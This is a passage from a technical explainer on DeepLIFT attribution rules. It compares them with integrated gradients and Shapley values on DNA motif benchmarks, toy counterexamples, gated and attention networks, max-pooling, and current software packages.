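4. Both TAL1 and GATA1 motifs get high scores on the "both" task.
5. On that task, scores are higher in sequences that contain both motifs than in sequences with only one.

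For GATA1, the first two swap tasks.

### What each method got wrong

Two of the differences between the methods can be shown side by side. A "miss" is a strong TAL1 match (log-odds above 7) that gets a total score of 0 or less on the "both" task even though the sequence contains both motifs.

| Method | Scores as matches get stronger | Misses on the "both" task |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation×input | sudden rise near log-odds of 7, then little change | none |
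| Gradient×input | sudden rise near log-odds of 7, then little change | some |
| Integrated gradients | gradual rise | some |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | gradual rise | some |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel everywhere | gradual rise | none |
| DeepLIFT, mixed rules | gradual rise | none |

The sudden rise is the same kind of jump as in the ReLU(x − 10) example, but in a trained network. A filter that detects a motif outputs zero until the letters match well enough, and a weak match that just crosses the threshold scores almost as much as a perfect one. Both gradient-based methods with this jump also gave much larger scores overall.

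The paper shows a sequence in which CAGTTG occurs by chance. It differs by one letter from CAGATG, the core of the TAL1 motif, and gradient×input and guided backpropagation give it too much importance. A random 200-letter sequence with this background's letter frequencies contains on average 0.8 such near-matches, counting only one reading direction. A biologist who trusted the inflated scores could therefore find a false motif in a large share of the sequences.

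Guided backpropagation had no misses, but it achieved this by being indiscriminate. It gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1 task, where they should count for nothing. The way it drops negative signals can produce exactly this. If TAL1 activates two hidden units, one of which raises the GATA1 logit by 1 while the other lowers it by 1, its true effect is 0. Guided backpropagation discards the negative route and reports only the positive one. Its scores on the "both" task were also no higher when GATA1 was present than when it was absent. (The paper files this under the fourth property, though by its own list it is the fifth.)

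The other methods' misses resemble what happens in the min network. A sequence counts as positive on the "both" task only if it has both motifs, and a network could calculate this by taking the smaller of two amounts of evidence. If a sequence has three TAL1 motifs and one GATA1 motif, TAL1 is the larger input, and every method in the table that had misses gives the larger input a score of 0. The authors found that using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer was enough to remove the misses.

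Sundararajan and colleagues defended such scores for the min function, so they might not agree that giving a plentiful motif no score is an error. The fourth property requires high scores for both motifs, so a method that gives either one no score fails by definition.

RevealCancel's scores were odd too, because they fell into tiers. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the tiers to sequences with several copies of a motif. The network only has to detect that TAL1 is present, so three copies share the credit, as the two inputs did in the saturated network. A strong match in such a sequence can therefore score lower than a weaker match that is the only copy in its sequence, which goes against the third property.

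### Why digits and DNA called for different rules

On the digits, applying RevealCancel at every layer worked best. On the DNA, the authors preferred a mixture, with Rescale in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. Both the mixture and RevealCancel alone avoided the misses, but RevealCancel alone produced more noise, with small scores scattered over letters outside any motif.

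They reason that the convolutional layers act as motif detectors. If a detector stays off, its input letters are probably background, and the Rescale rule suppresses the noise that RevealCancel can pick up below a threshold. In the fully connected layer, the inputs are amounts of evidence for whole motifs rather than single letters, so a conflict between two inputs that cancel is more likely to be meaningful.

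The paper doesn't say why the digits didn't need the same treatment, but the references may be part of the reason. Most of an MNIST image is black, and so is the reference, so a filter over the background receives no positive or negative terms. In the DNA experiment, every position differs from the reference. An A differs by +0.7 in its own channel and by −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3 in the other three. Every filter therefore receives both positive and negative terms at every position, which is when RevealCancel picks up noise.

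Kundaje Lab made the mixture the recommended setting for DNA in its software and named it "GenomicsDefault". The evidence for it in 2017 came from one small network and one artificial dataset. The researchers judged most of the five properties from scatter plots and mainly counted the misses. (The caption of those plots assigns red to two groups of sequences; judging from the text, the TAL1-only group should be green.) They also knew where the motifs were but not what the network had learned. If the network had recognized a sequence without using one of its TAL1 copies, a score of 0 for that copy would have been correct. Deleting the copy and running the network again would show whether the network had used it.

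Later work on the same data has mostly checked the software. The Stanford notebook calculates Rescale scores for all 800 test sequences and three tasks, once with the original code and once with DeepExplain, a separate program. Matching scores differ by at most about 0.000003. The notebook also marks one sequence as an example of the misses and another as an example of guided backpropagation's stray scores. The SHAP tutorial plots scores for only three sequences, all containing both motifs. It explains the network's final probability for the "both" task, although the DeepLIFT authors recommend explaining the logit.

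### A harder DNA test

Real regulatory DNA is less random than these sequences. GATA1 and TAL1 are known to bind as a pair, and *TIANA*, a method that uses an attention network to find cooperating proteins, gives the distance between their motifs as 7 to 9 letters. In the 2017 simulation, the positions of the two motifs were independent, so a network could solve every task by checking for each motif separately.

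Two of DeepLIFT's authors later criticized this kind of simulation. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2022) gives an example of how it can mislead. GradCAM, a method from computer vision, weights each filter by its average gradient over the whole input, regardless of position. Other researchers had found that a variant of it did well on a simplified task in which the network only had to detect one TAL1 motif. The motif's core has six letters, so a single first-layer filter could probably recognize it, and position and context didn't matter. The same variant did poorly on more realistic data.

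To make that data, Prakash and colleagues started from real stretches of accessible DNA, 400 letters long, from five human cell types. They used standard software to find the motifs in each one, shuffled the sequence to destroy everything else, and put the motifs back where they had been. The negative sequences also contained motifs, so the network had to learn which combinations and positions mattered. This task was much harder, and the networks ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one between 77% and 85% of the time.

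They then compared 19 variants of attribution methods on two networks per cell type. For each sequence, they ranked the letters by the size of their scores and checked how well the ranking separated motif letters from the rest. DeepLIFT tended to perform best, followed by in-silico mutagenesis. Saturation may have hurt mutagenesis, since changing one letter does not always disrupt a motif. Prakash and colleagues also consider the possibility that some of the motifs they counted as correct had no effect in their context, so mutagenesis correctly gave them low scores. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient×input, probably because the points on its path are blends of letters that were absent from the network's training data.

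Using Rescale in every layer worked about as well as the mixed setting, which was slightly better only on the weaker of the two networks. The clear advantage of RevealCancel in the 2017 simulation therefore did not carry over to more realistic sequences. This is reassuring for users of Captum and other packages that offer only the Rescale rule. The choice of reference, which a later section covers, made a much bigger difference.

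The newer test may be less sensitive to the errors that RevealCancel corrects. It ranked letters by the absolute value of their scores, so a motif with a large negative score counted as found, although it would have been a miss by the 2017 standard. The main comparison also averaged the scores over 20 references, and a motif that cancels against one reference may not cancel against another. Since Shrikumar and Kundaje worked on both studies, other groups need to confirm DeepLIFT's first place.

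The last step of the backward pass may lose information. DeepLIFT sometimes located motifs better when Prakash and colleagues calculated the scores at the first convolutional layer, rather than at the input, and spread them over the letters that each filter covers. They don't know why scores can get worse closer to the input. Kundaje Lab similarly advises that, for some image tasks, scores for a higher convolutional layer may be more useful than scores for pixels.

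A sharper test of RevealCancel would use sequences whose label depends on a pair of motifs. *TIANA* used such data for its own method, planting both motifs in 20,000 positive genomic sequences and exactly one of the two in each of 20,000 negatives. In the 2017 "both" task, by contrast, a third of the negatives contained no motif. Researchers can now build such simulations with *inMOTIFin* (2025), a Python package that inserts motifs into DNA according to rules the user sets.

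## Two networks that compute the same function and receive different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues raised the main theoretical objection to DeepLIFT in the paper that introduced integrated gradients, and it requires no trained network or data. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, however differently the networks are built. Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks the same scores. They argue for this requirement on the grounds that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the input features, and this definition doesn't involve the units in between.

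Gradients meet the requirement, because a function's derivatives depend only on the function. Gradient×input and integrated gradients also meet it, because they use only gradients of the output with respect to the inputs, as do Shapley values, which use only outputs. DeepLIFT's rules use the activations of hidden units, which can differ between networks that compute the same function.

### The counterexample

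The appendix to the paper gives two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They differ only in where they subtract the 1. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1), so the outputs are equal. If x₁ is below 1, the first expression is negative and the second is 0. Neither outer ReLU then receives a positive number, and both outputs are 0. (Some versions of g pass x₁ through one more ReLU first, giving ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). This changes neither the function nor any score below.)

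With (0, 0) as the reference and (3, 1) as the input, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule divides this rise as follows:

- In f, the two inner ReLUs have a multiplier of 1. The pre-activation of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × ½ = −0.5 for x₂.
- In g, the pre-activation x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2, so that ReLU has a multiplier of ⅔. The pre-activation of the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The scores are 3 × ⅔ = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

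Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both compute ReLU(2α − 1), so the gradient is (0, 0) on the first half and (1, −1) on the second. The Shapley values are also 1.5 and −0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also gives the two networks different scores, but this depends on the version of LRP. If each unit divides its relevance without counting the bias, LRP gives the same scores as Rescale. If the bias counts, as in the basic rule described earlier, LRP equals gradient×input in a ReLU network and gives both networks scores of 3 and −1.

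### Why the totals agree and the shares do not

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general. In the notation used here, the inequality they print is

Δy/Δx ≠ (Δy/Δh) × (Δh/Δx)

This is wrong as written, because the two Δh terms cancel and the sides are equal whenever h has changed. In a chain of units with one input each, finite differences combine exactly as derivatives do. A network with a single input feature can't show the failure either, since that feature always receives all of Δy.

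The failure needs a unit with several inputs. For the change from (0, 0) to (3, 1), summation-to-delta says only that the multipliers m₁ and m₂ must satisfy

3m₁ + m₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of multipliers satisfy the summation-to-delta equation. The multipliers are ½ and −½ in f, and ⅔ and −1 in g. The function alone determines its partial derivatives, because each one describes how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

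DeepLIFT's chain rule is still valid, so by the earlier proof the scores add up to the correct total in both networks. But the two networks compute different intermediate totals, and the rules divide each one in proportion to its terms. Each input's share therefore depends on how the network builds the function.

### The same architecture with different biases

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a network often has more parameters than its function needs. Training could then end at either of two sets of parameters for the same function, depending on the random starting point, so a pair like the one in the counterexample could arise even though nobody trains a network to be a rewritten copy of another.

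Their own example fits this description closely. Both networks have two hidden ReLUs and one output ReLU, with the same weights, and only the bias of −1 moves from one layer to the other. It can also be shared between the layers. For any t between 0 and 1, the network

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − t) − (1 − t) − ReLU(x₂))

computes the same function, and a calculation with the Rescale rule gives scores of (3 − t)/(2 − t) and −1/(2 − t) at (3, 1). Training has no reason to prefer one value of t, because the network's error is the same for all of them.

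| Bias in the first layer | Bias in the second layer | Rescale scores at (3, 1) | Rescale scores at (3, 1.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.03 and −0.02 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.67 and −0.67 | 0.05 and −0.04 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1.99 |

In the last column, the output at (3, 1.99) is 0.01 in every row, yet the score of x₁ in g is more than 60 times its score in f. The outer ReLU of g has a reference pre-activation of exactly 0, which is the condition for a jump in Rescale scores. If x₂ rises to 2.01, both scores in g become 0.

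*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018), which shares two authors with the DeepLIFT paper, acknowledges that DeepLIFT uses a network's internal structure and so could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks. The table shows that the difference can be more than slight.

DeepLIFT's scores stay the same under the two most familiar parameter changes that preserve a ReLU network's function. One is swapping two hidden units together with their weights. The other is multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, because the two factors cancel in the chain rule.

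### A score for an input that does nothing

A third network can compute f − g. Its output is 0 for every input, so neither x₁ nor x₂ affects it. The Linear rule subtracts the scores of g from those of f, which at (3, 1) leaves −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

DeepLIFT's scores for f − g violate Sensitivity(b), a separate axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues that requires a score of zero for any variable on which the function does not depend. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 taxonomy, is therefore wrong to list DeepLIFT as satisfying this axiom without conditions. Any other method that handles weighted sums of outputs as DeepLIFT does also violates the axiom if it gives two equivalent networks different scores, because it then gives nonzero scores to their difference, a network that always outputs 0.

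A path method adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues, drawing on a theorem by the game theorist Eric Friedman, say that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), completeness and linearity, though they note that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, do too. Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of networks to be the same weighted sum of their scores. Their case for integrated gradients, which follows the straight line, is that no other single path always treats interchangeable features alike.

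### RevealCancel passes this test and fails another

RevealCancel gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both f and g. In f, the outer ReLU starts at −1 and receives a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −1. In g, it starts at 0 and receives 2 and −1. In both cases the positive part raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 1.5. The same holds for every value of t.

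But RevealCancel is sensitive to something that never affects Rescale, the order in which a network adds up a sum. Take the earlier example ReLU(a + b − c), with a reference of zeros and an input of (1, 3, 2). Now let a separate linear unit compute u = b − c first, so that the output is ReLU(a + u):

| Method | a + b − c in one step | b − c in a separate unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1, 3 and −2 | 1, 3 and −2 |
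| RevealCancel | 0.75, 2.25 and −1 | 1, 3 and −2 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.83, 2.33 and −1.17 | 0.83, 2.33 and −1.17 |

The unit u rises by 1, so the signed Linear rule puts that whole change in the positive group, including the −2 from c. The ReLU's input then has no negative part, so RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. Rescale's scores don't change, because the multipliers of weighted sums are just the weights, which combine exactly.

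Batch normalization could have this effect in ordinary networks. After training, it multiplies each unit's value by one constant and adds another. If it runs as a separate step between a weighted sum and a ReLU, the published rules put the whole change in one group, and RevealCancel again gives Rescale's scores. Engineers often merge this step into the preceding weights to make a network faster. Merging doesn't change the function but would restore the two groups, so a user of RevealCancel should record whether the step was merged before scoring.

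RevealCancel can also credit an input that has no effect. Let two hidden ReLUs both copy a positive input s, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x + s₁ − s₂)

The two copies of s always cancel, so y depends only on x. With a reference of zeros and both inputs at 1, the positive part is 2 and the negative part is −1, and RevealCancel gives them multipliers of 0.75 and 0.5. The score of x is 0.75, and the score of s is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If s is 10, its score is about 0.45, and as s grows further, its score approaches half the output. Rescale uses one multiplier for both copies, so it gives s a score of exactly 0.

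A similar construction can badly distort the heat map of a full-sized image network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applied one to VGG19, a convolutional network, in a setting where parts of the image have no connection to the output being explained. It added two neurons that collect the activations from all the disconnected regions with opposite signs, so that they cancel in the next layer and the outputs stay the same. But LRP's z⁺ rule, which passes relevance only along positive terms, moved nearly all the credit to the disconnected regions. The paper ran this test on LRP, not DeepLIFT. By the calculation above, Rescale would resist the change, while RevealCancel could give the disconnected regions some credit.

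### An average at each unit, or one average along a path

Rescale and integrated gradients agree in a network with one hidden layer, as noted earlier, because each pre-activation z then changes at a constant rate. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* proves the same for any single unit h = σ(z), where z is a weighted sum plus a bias and σ can be any nonlinear function. The integrated-gradients score of input i is

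wᵢΔxᵢ × ∫₀¹ σ′(z⁰ + αΔz) dα = wᵢΔxᵢ × Δh/Δz

which is the Rescale score. The paper concludes that Rescale is integrated gradients applied layer by layer. The theorem covers one layer at a time, not a whole network. Each layer gets its own straight line, drawn between its own reference activations and its own actual activations. When the network's input moves along a straight line, the activations of a hidden layer usually do not.

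Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje worked out what integrated gradients looks like from inside a hidden layer. They started from conductance, a score for hidden units that Dhamdhere and colleagues had proposed:

Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

On the straight line, xᵢ − rᵢ is the rate at which input i changes with α. Moving the sum inside the integral and applying the ordinary chain rule turns the expression into

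∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

This adds up the output's gradient along the path the hidden activations take. Rescale replaces that path with a straight line between its ends.

In g, the two paths are easy to compare. Let p = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and q = ReLU(x₂) be the hidden units, and let the input move from (0, 0) to (3, 1):

| α | p | q | p − q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | −⅓ | 0 |
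| ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The real path bends because q starts to rise before p does. The output doesn't change until α = ½. From then on, p rises by 1.5 and q by 0.5, so they contribute 1.5 and −0.5. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), q never exceeds p, so the output changes from the start, and p and q contribute 2 and −1, as under Rescale. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoints, where p − q is 0 and 1, so it doesn't account for the dip below zero between them. In f, with positive inputs, the hidden activations move in a straight line, and the two methods agree.

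Predicting when this matters in a trained network is hard without computing both sets of scores. A bend occurs only if hidden units switch at different points along the path, and it changes the result only if some later unit responds differently along the two routes.

### When do the two methods coincide?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives conditions under which Rescale and integrated gradients should coincide "in the small-input-increment limit". The network must consist of linear layers and monotone nonlinear functions, such as the ReLU, with a single reference and no skip connections or attention. The paper credits the result to Ancona and colleagues and gives no proof.

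The claim is true but weak. If the nonlinear functions are smooth and the input is very close to the reference, every average slope is close to the derivative, so both methods approach the gradient multiplied by the difference from the reference, whether or not the functions are monotone. In a ReLU network, if the input is close enough to the reference, no unit switches on or off partway along the path, and the methods agree exactly.

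References are rarely that close to the input. The network g meets all of the stated conditions, so it can show what happens further away. For the input (3s, s) and the reference (0, 0), both methods give scores of 0 until s reaches ½, where the output begins to rise above 0. For every larger s, Rescale gives x₁ exactly 0.5 more than integrated gradients does, and x₂ 0.5 less. Agreement in the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the two methods will agree when a user chooses a black image as the reference.

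The same network is a counterexample to two other statements in the taxonomy. The first is a table entry that lists Rescale as implementation invariant, although another table lists this property as conditional. The second is that DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT-style scores over several references, calculates Shapley values exactly for networks of linear and ReLU layers if there is only one reference. With one reference, DeepSHAP gives the same scores as Rescale, which for g are 2 and −1, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

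### How much the objection should count

This difference in scores matters most when someone compares networks. Suppose a researcher trains the same architecture five times and finds that x₁ has a score of 2 in one network and 1.5 in the others. If the scores come from exact integrated gradients with the same reference, the first network must compute a different function. If they come from DeepLIFT, it might compute the same function with its bias in a different layer. Averaging over the five networks would reduce this variation without showing what caused it.

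Ranking the features of many inputs to a single network is safer, because the structure stays fixed. The credit can still be divided incorrectly, though. In the scores for g, x₁ gets more credit than it does under either integrated gradients or the Shapley value. A practical check is to calculate integrated gradients for a sample of inputs, with the same reference. Where the two sets of scores agree, the layer-by-layer shortcut has caused no visible error.

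Scores for hidden units must depend on the network's structure, since equivalent networks need not have the same hidden units. This dependence could also help an engineer who plans to remove parts of a network. The network f − g reads both its inputs, while one that simply outputs 0 reads neither, so the two may behave differently after an edit. But DeepLIFT's input scores are a poor guide to such facts. Rescale gives the copied input s a score of 0, although that network reads it twice, and a score of 2 doesn't show where the bias is in g.

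The stronger defense of DeepLIFT is its speed. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested scores for hidden units on the digit network from the DeepLIFT paper. They reset the 10% of units that had moved furthest from their reference activations and compared the change in the centred logit with the sum of those units' scores. DeepLIFT's default mixture of rules had an average error 8% lower than integrated gradients in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second. It took 15 seconds, against 564 for integrated gradients with 10 steps, though Shrikumar and colleagues say better batching would narrow the gap. Multiplying the plain gradient by the difference-from-reference did about as well as integrated gradients, so the test probably contained few situations like the one in g. Shrikumar and colleagues still caution that DeepLIFT may not always be the better choice, because it lacks the guarantee.

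### Features that carry the same information

Implementation invariance applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, such as the same measurement recorded twice. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make identical predictions on all real cases, but they are different functions. At (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley value each assign scores of (2, 0) to the first model, (0, 2) to the second and (1, 1) to the third.

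Sengupta and colleagues propose an axiom for this situation, which requires redundant features to receive a consistent explanation, and state that DeepLIFT violates it in general. Their proof uses the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with unequal weights, where two identical features get unequal scores. The arithmetic is right, but integrated gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT for any linear model, so the result is not specific to DeepLIFT. Whether the scores are wrong is also debatable, because the model responds more strongly to one feature than to the other.

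Their experiment supports this. They duplicated one sensor channel in data of the kind used to recognize human activities, then scored the original and the copy. DeepLIFT gave the original 0.38 and the copy 0.36, and integrated gradients gave them 0.42 and 0.40. Both methods split the credit almost evenly, which makes an important measurement look half as important as it is. A user who knows which features are duplicates can add their scores, which sum to 2 in each of the three models above.

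## A product of two units: gates, attention and what current software computes

The rules described so far cover weighted sums and functions of one input. Many networks also multiply two units together, and both can change between the reference and the actual input. Ancona and colleagues show with a small function that the Rescale rule alone is not enough for this:

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

The two factors are u = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and v = ReLU(x₂). From the reference (0, 0) to the input (3, 2), both factors rise from 0 to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 4. The Rescale multiplier is ⅔ for the first ReLU, whose pre-activation goes from −1 to 2, and 1 for the second.

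DeepLIFT also needs multipliers for the multiplication itself. Ordinary derivatives would give u a multiplier of v = 2 and v a multiplier of u = 2. The score of x₁ would then be 2 × ⅔ × 3 = 4, and the score of x₂ would be 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The scores would add up to 8, which is twice the change in the output.

The change in a product has three terms:

Δh = v⁰Δu + u⁰Δv + ΔuΔv

The first two are the effects each factor would have had alone. The third exists only because both factors changed, and the ordinary derivatives count it twice, once for each factor. The error is therefore always ΔuΔv, which is 4 here. If only one factor changes, the error is zero, so multiplying by a fixed weight never causes one.

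### The symmetric product rule

The 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues already had a rule for products. It gives each factor half of the shared term:

m(u, h) = v⁰ + ½Δv

m(v, h) = u⁰ + ½Δu

Each multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. In the example, both multipliers are 1, so x₁ and x₂ each get a score of 2.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
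|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, ordinary derivatives at the product | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rescale, symmetric product rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The preprint calls these multipliers "viable choices", since any other division of the shared term would also satisfy summation-to-delta. A better argument for the equal split is that it gives the Shapley values of the two factors. The effect of u is v⁰Δu if it changes first and (v⁰ + Δv)Δu if it changes second, and the rule's score for u is the average of the two.

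Integrated gradients differs because the hidden units don't move in a straight line. The factor v rises from the start of the path, but u stays at 0 for the first third. By the time x₁ begins to have an effect, v is already 0.67, so x₁ gets more of the credit.

With three factors, the rule's scores depend on how the multiplications are grouped. Let a, b and c all go from 0 to 1. If a program calculates (a × b) × c, the rule gives c a score of ½ and a and b ¼ each. If it calculates a × (b × c), a gets ½ and b and c get ¼ each. The Shapley values and integrated gradients are ⅓ for each factor in both cases.

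### Gates in recurrent networks

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory c from each step to the next:

new c = f × old c + i × g

output = o × tanh(new c)

Here g is the new content, and the gates f, i and o are sigmoid units with values between 0 and 1. The gate f controls how much of the old memory to keep, i controls how much new content to add, and o controls how much of the memory to output. All three gates depend on the input, so every step contains three products of changing quantities.

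The double counting grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose an early word raises the memory from 0 to 1, and ten forget gates then multiply it. Each gate is 0.5 on the reference and 0.9 on the input. The final memory is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With ordinary derivatives, the scores of the word and the ten gates add up to about 1.90, more than five times the actual change.

Ancona and colleagues report that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and gave no meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates. Their version of DeepLIFT had no product rule, so this finding isn't evidence against the symmetric product rule. The preprint had presented gated memory units as a strength of DeepLIFT because it can pass credit through a saturated sigmoid. But in later notes on its code, Kundaje Lab says that DeepLIFT was not designed for multiplications with gates.

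### Treating a gate as a fixed weight

Some researchers avoid the problem by treating the gate's actual value as a constant weight, so the other factor gets all the credit. According to Kundaje Lab, Poerner and colleagues did this when they tested DeepLIFT on language tasks in 2018, much as Arras and colleagues had done for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

This works for LRP, which divides up the value of the product and can pass all of it to one factor. DeepLIFT divides the product's difference from its reference value, and this method can leave part of that difference unassigned. Suppose the memory is 2 on both the reference and the input, while the gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The memory scores 0 because it hasn't changed, and the gate scores 0 by design, so the rise of 1.6 is assigned to neither. The symmetric rule assigns all of it to the gate.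 In general, the fixed-weight method omits the reference memory times the change in the gate, so it is exact only if the reference memory or the change in the gate is 0.

The method suits a user who wants to know which words supplied the content that reached the output, but it can hide the effect of words that act through the gates. In a film review, the word "but" might matter mainly because it closes a forget gate on the praise that came before it. Poerner and colleagues found LRP and DeepLIFT to be the most consistent of the methods they compared, so fixed gates can work in practice. But they didn't compare fixed gates with a symmetric rule, and Kundaje Lab says it has not studied whether the approach is appropriate.

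### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply changing quantities together in every layer. For each word or word fragment, called a token, an attention layer calculates three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a logit. A softmax turns the logits into attention weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. The queries, keys, values and attention weights all depend on the input.

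In one term of that sum, for example, the attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the value from 0 to 4, so their product rises from 0 to 3. Ordinary derivatives assign 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the weight and 0.75 × 4 = 3 to the value, for a total that is 1 more than the actual change. The symmetric rule assigns 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the weight and 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 to the value. Holding the attention weight fixed assigns all 3 to the value and nothing to the queries and keys that produced the weight.

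### Running DeepLIFT as modified backpropagation

How a program implements DeepLIFT determines whether it handles products correctly. Most packages build on the result by Ancona and colleagues that the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinear function's derivative replaced by the ratio of its output change to its input change. That result covers only networks without multiplicative units. In the product uv, u is multiplied by v, which has no single value to use as a weight.

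Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow store a backward function for each operation, and a DeepLIFT package replaces those for nonlinear functions. The package also needs the reference values, so Captum joins the input and the reference into one double-sized batch and runs the network once. During the backward pass, it splits the stored values of each nonlinear function in half and subtracts one half from the other.

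RevealCancel doesn't fit this scheme. The backward function of a ReLU receives one number from the layer above and returns one number, but RevealCancel needs separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts. Those parts also depend on the individual terms of the weighted sum, while the ReLU receives only the total. The weighted sum would need a new backward function too.

The Kundaje Lab's original code therefore rebuilds the whole network from its own layers. This makes RevealCancel possible but limits which networks the code can handle. Its notes list dense and convolutional layers and a few common activation functions as supported, and the lab tested the code with TensorFlow 1.14, released in 2019.

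### Max-pooling

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a window, needs its own rule because the unit that is largest on the reference may not be the largest on the actual input. Suppose a window holds (5, 1) on the reference and (2, 3) on the input. The output falls from 5 to 3.

| Rule | Score of the first unit | Score of the second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 0 | 2 | 2 |
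| Max rule in the 2016 preprint | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Captum's max-pooling rule | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Maxout rule in the 2016 preprint | −2.4 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Shapley value | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

The ordinary derivative passes a multiplier of 1 to the current winner, so the scores sum to 2 even though the output fell by 2. The preprint's rule gives the winner the whole change in the output. This corrects the sum but attributes the fall to the second unit, although that unit rose. If the second unit had also been 3 on the reference, its difference-from-reference would be 0 and the multiplier would be −2/0, which is undefined.

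Captum assigns a rise in the output to the unit with the largest value on the actual input, and a fall to the unit with the largest value on the reference. If the output rose, that unit's new value equals the new output and its reference value was no higher than the old output, so it rose at least as much as the output. Likewise, if the output fell, the unit assigned the fall dropped at least as much. The multiplier therefore never requires dividing by zero and always lies between 0 and 1.

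The preprint's rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, instead follows the straight line from the reference to the input. It credits each weighted sum for the part of the line where that sum is the largest. In this window, the first unit is the largest for 80% of the line, so it gets 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4. That is much closer to the Shapley value, but the rule has to find every point where a different sum becomes the largest.

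If all the units in a window have the same reference value, the ordinary derivative gives the right sum. The Kundaje Lab says max-pooling errors have not been a salient problem in its own work.

Software bugs can matter as much as the choice of rule. A GitHub report describes an error introduced in Captum's max-pooling code between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0. After a change in data format, the code used only the first entry of a gradient tensor when it should have used every entry. The 2026 source code uses the whole tensor.

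### Five packages compared

The next table compares five packages. The entries for DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues, and for SHAP's DeepExplainer come from Kundaje Lab's notes, which were written in 2022 or earlier. The entries for innsight, an R package, come from its source file *R/DeepLift.R*.

| Package | Nonlinear functions | Products of two changing units | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
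| Original DeepLIFT code | Rescale, RevealCancel or a mixture | No rule | Not among the layers listed in its notes |
| DeepExplain | Rescale | Ordinary derivative | Ordinary derivative |
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | Rescale | Symmetric rule | Winner on the input or on the reference |
| Captum, 2026 source | Rescale | Symmetric rule | Winner on the input or on the reference |
| innsight | Rescale or RevealCancel | No rule described | Winner on the input, or an even spread over the window |

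No package in the table offers both RevealCancel and a rule for products. For networks with gates or attention, Kundaje Lab recommends SHAP's DeepExplainer. It also notes that DeepExplainer can be slow for many examples with a single reference, because it processes one example at a time with all its references, while DeepExplain applies one reference to a whole batch of examples.

According to the innsight documentation, the package's default for max-pooling can violate summation-to-delta when the unit with the maximum value differs between the input and the reference. The alternative is to treat the layer as average pooling during the backward pass, which also gives credit to units far below the maximum.

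### Captum's rules for products and quotients

Captum used to apply DeepLIFT's rules only to modules, the named building blocks of a PyTorch model. If a programmer wrote a multiplication or an exponential directly in the code, Captum used the ordinary derivative. Captum's 2026 source code also intercepts many of these direct operations while the network runs.

For multiplication, division, minimum and maximum, it uses one formula. If an operation f takes two values, a and b, the contribution of a is

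½[f(a, b) − f(a⁰, b)] + ½[f(a, b⁰) − f(a⁰, b⁰)]

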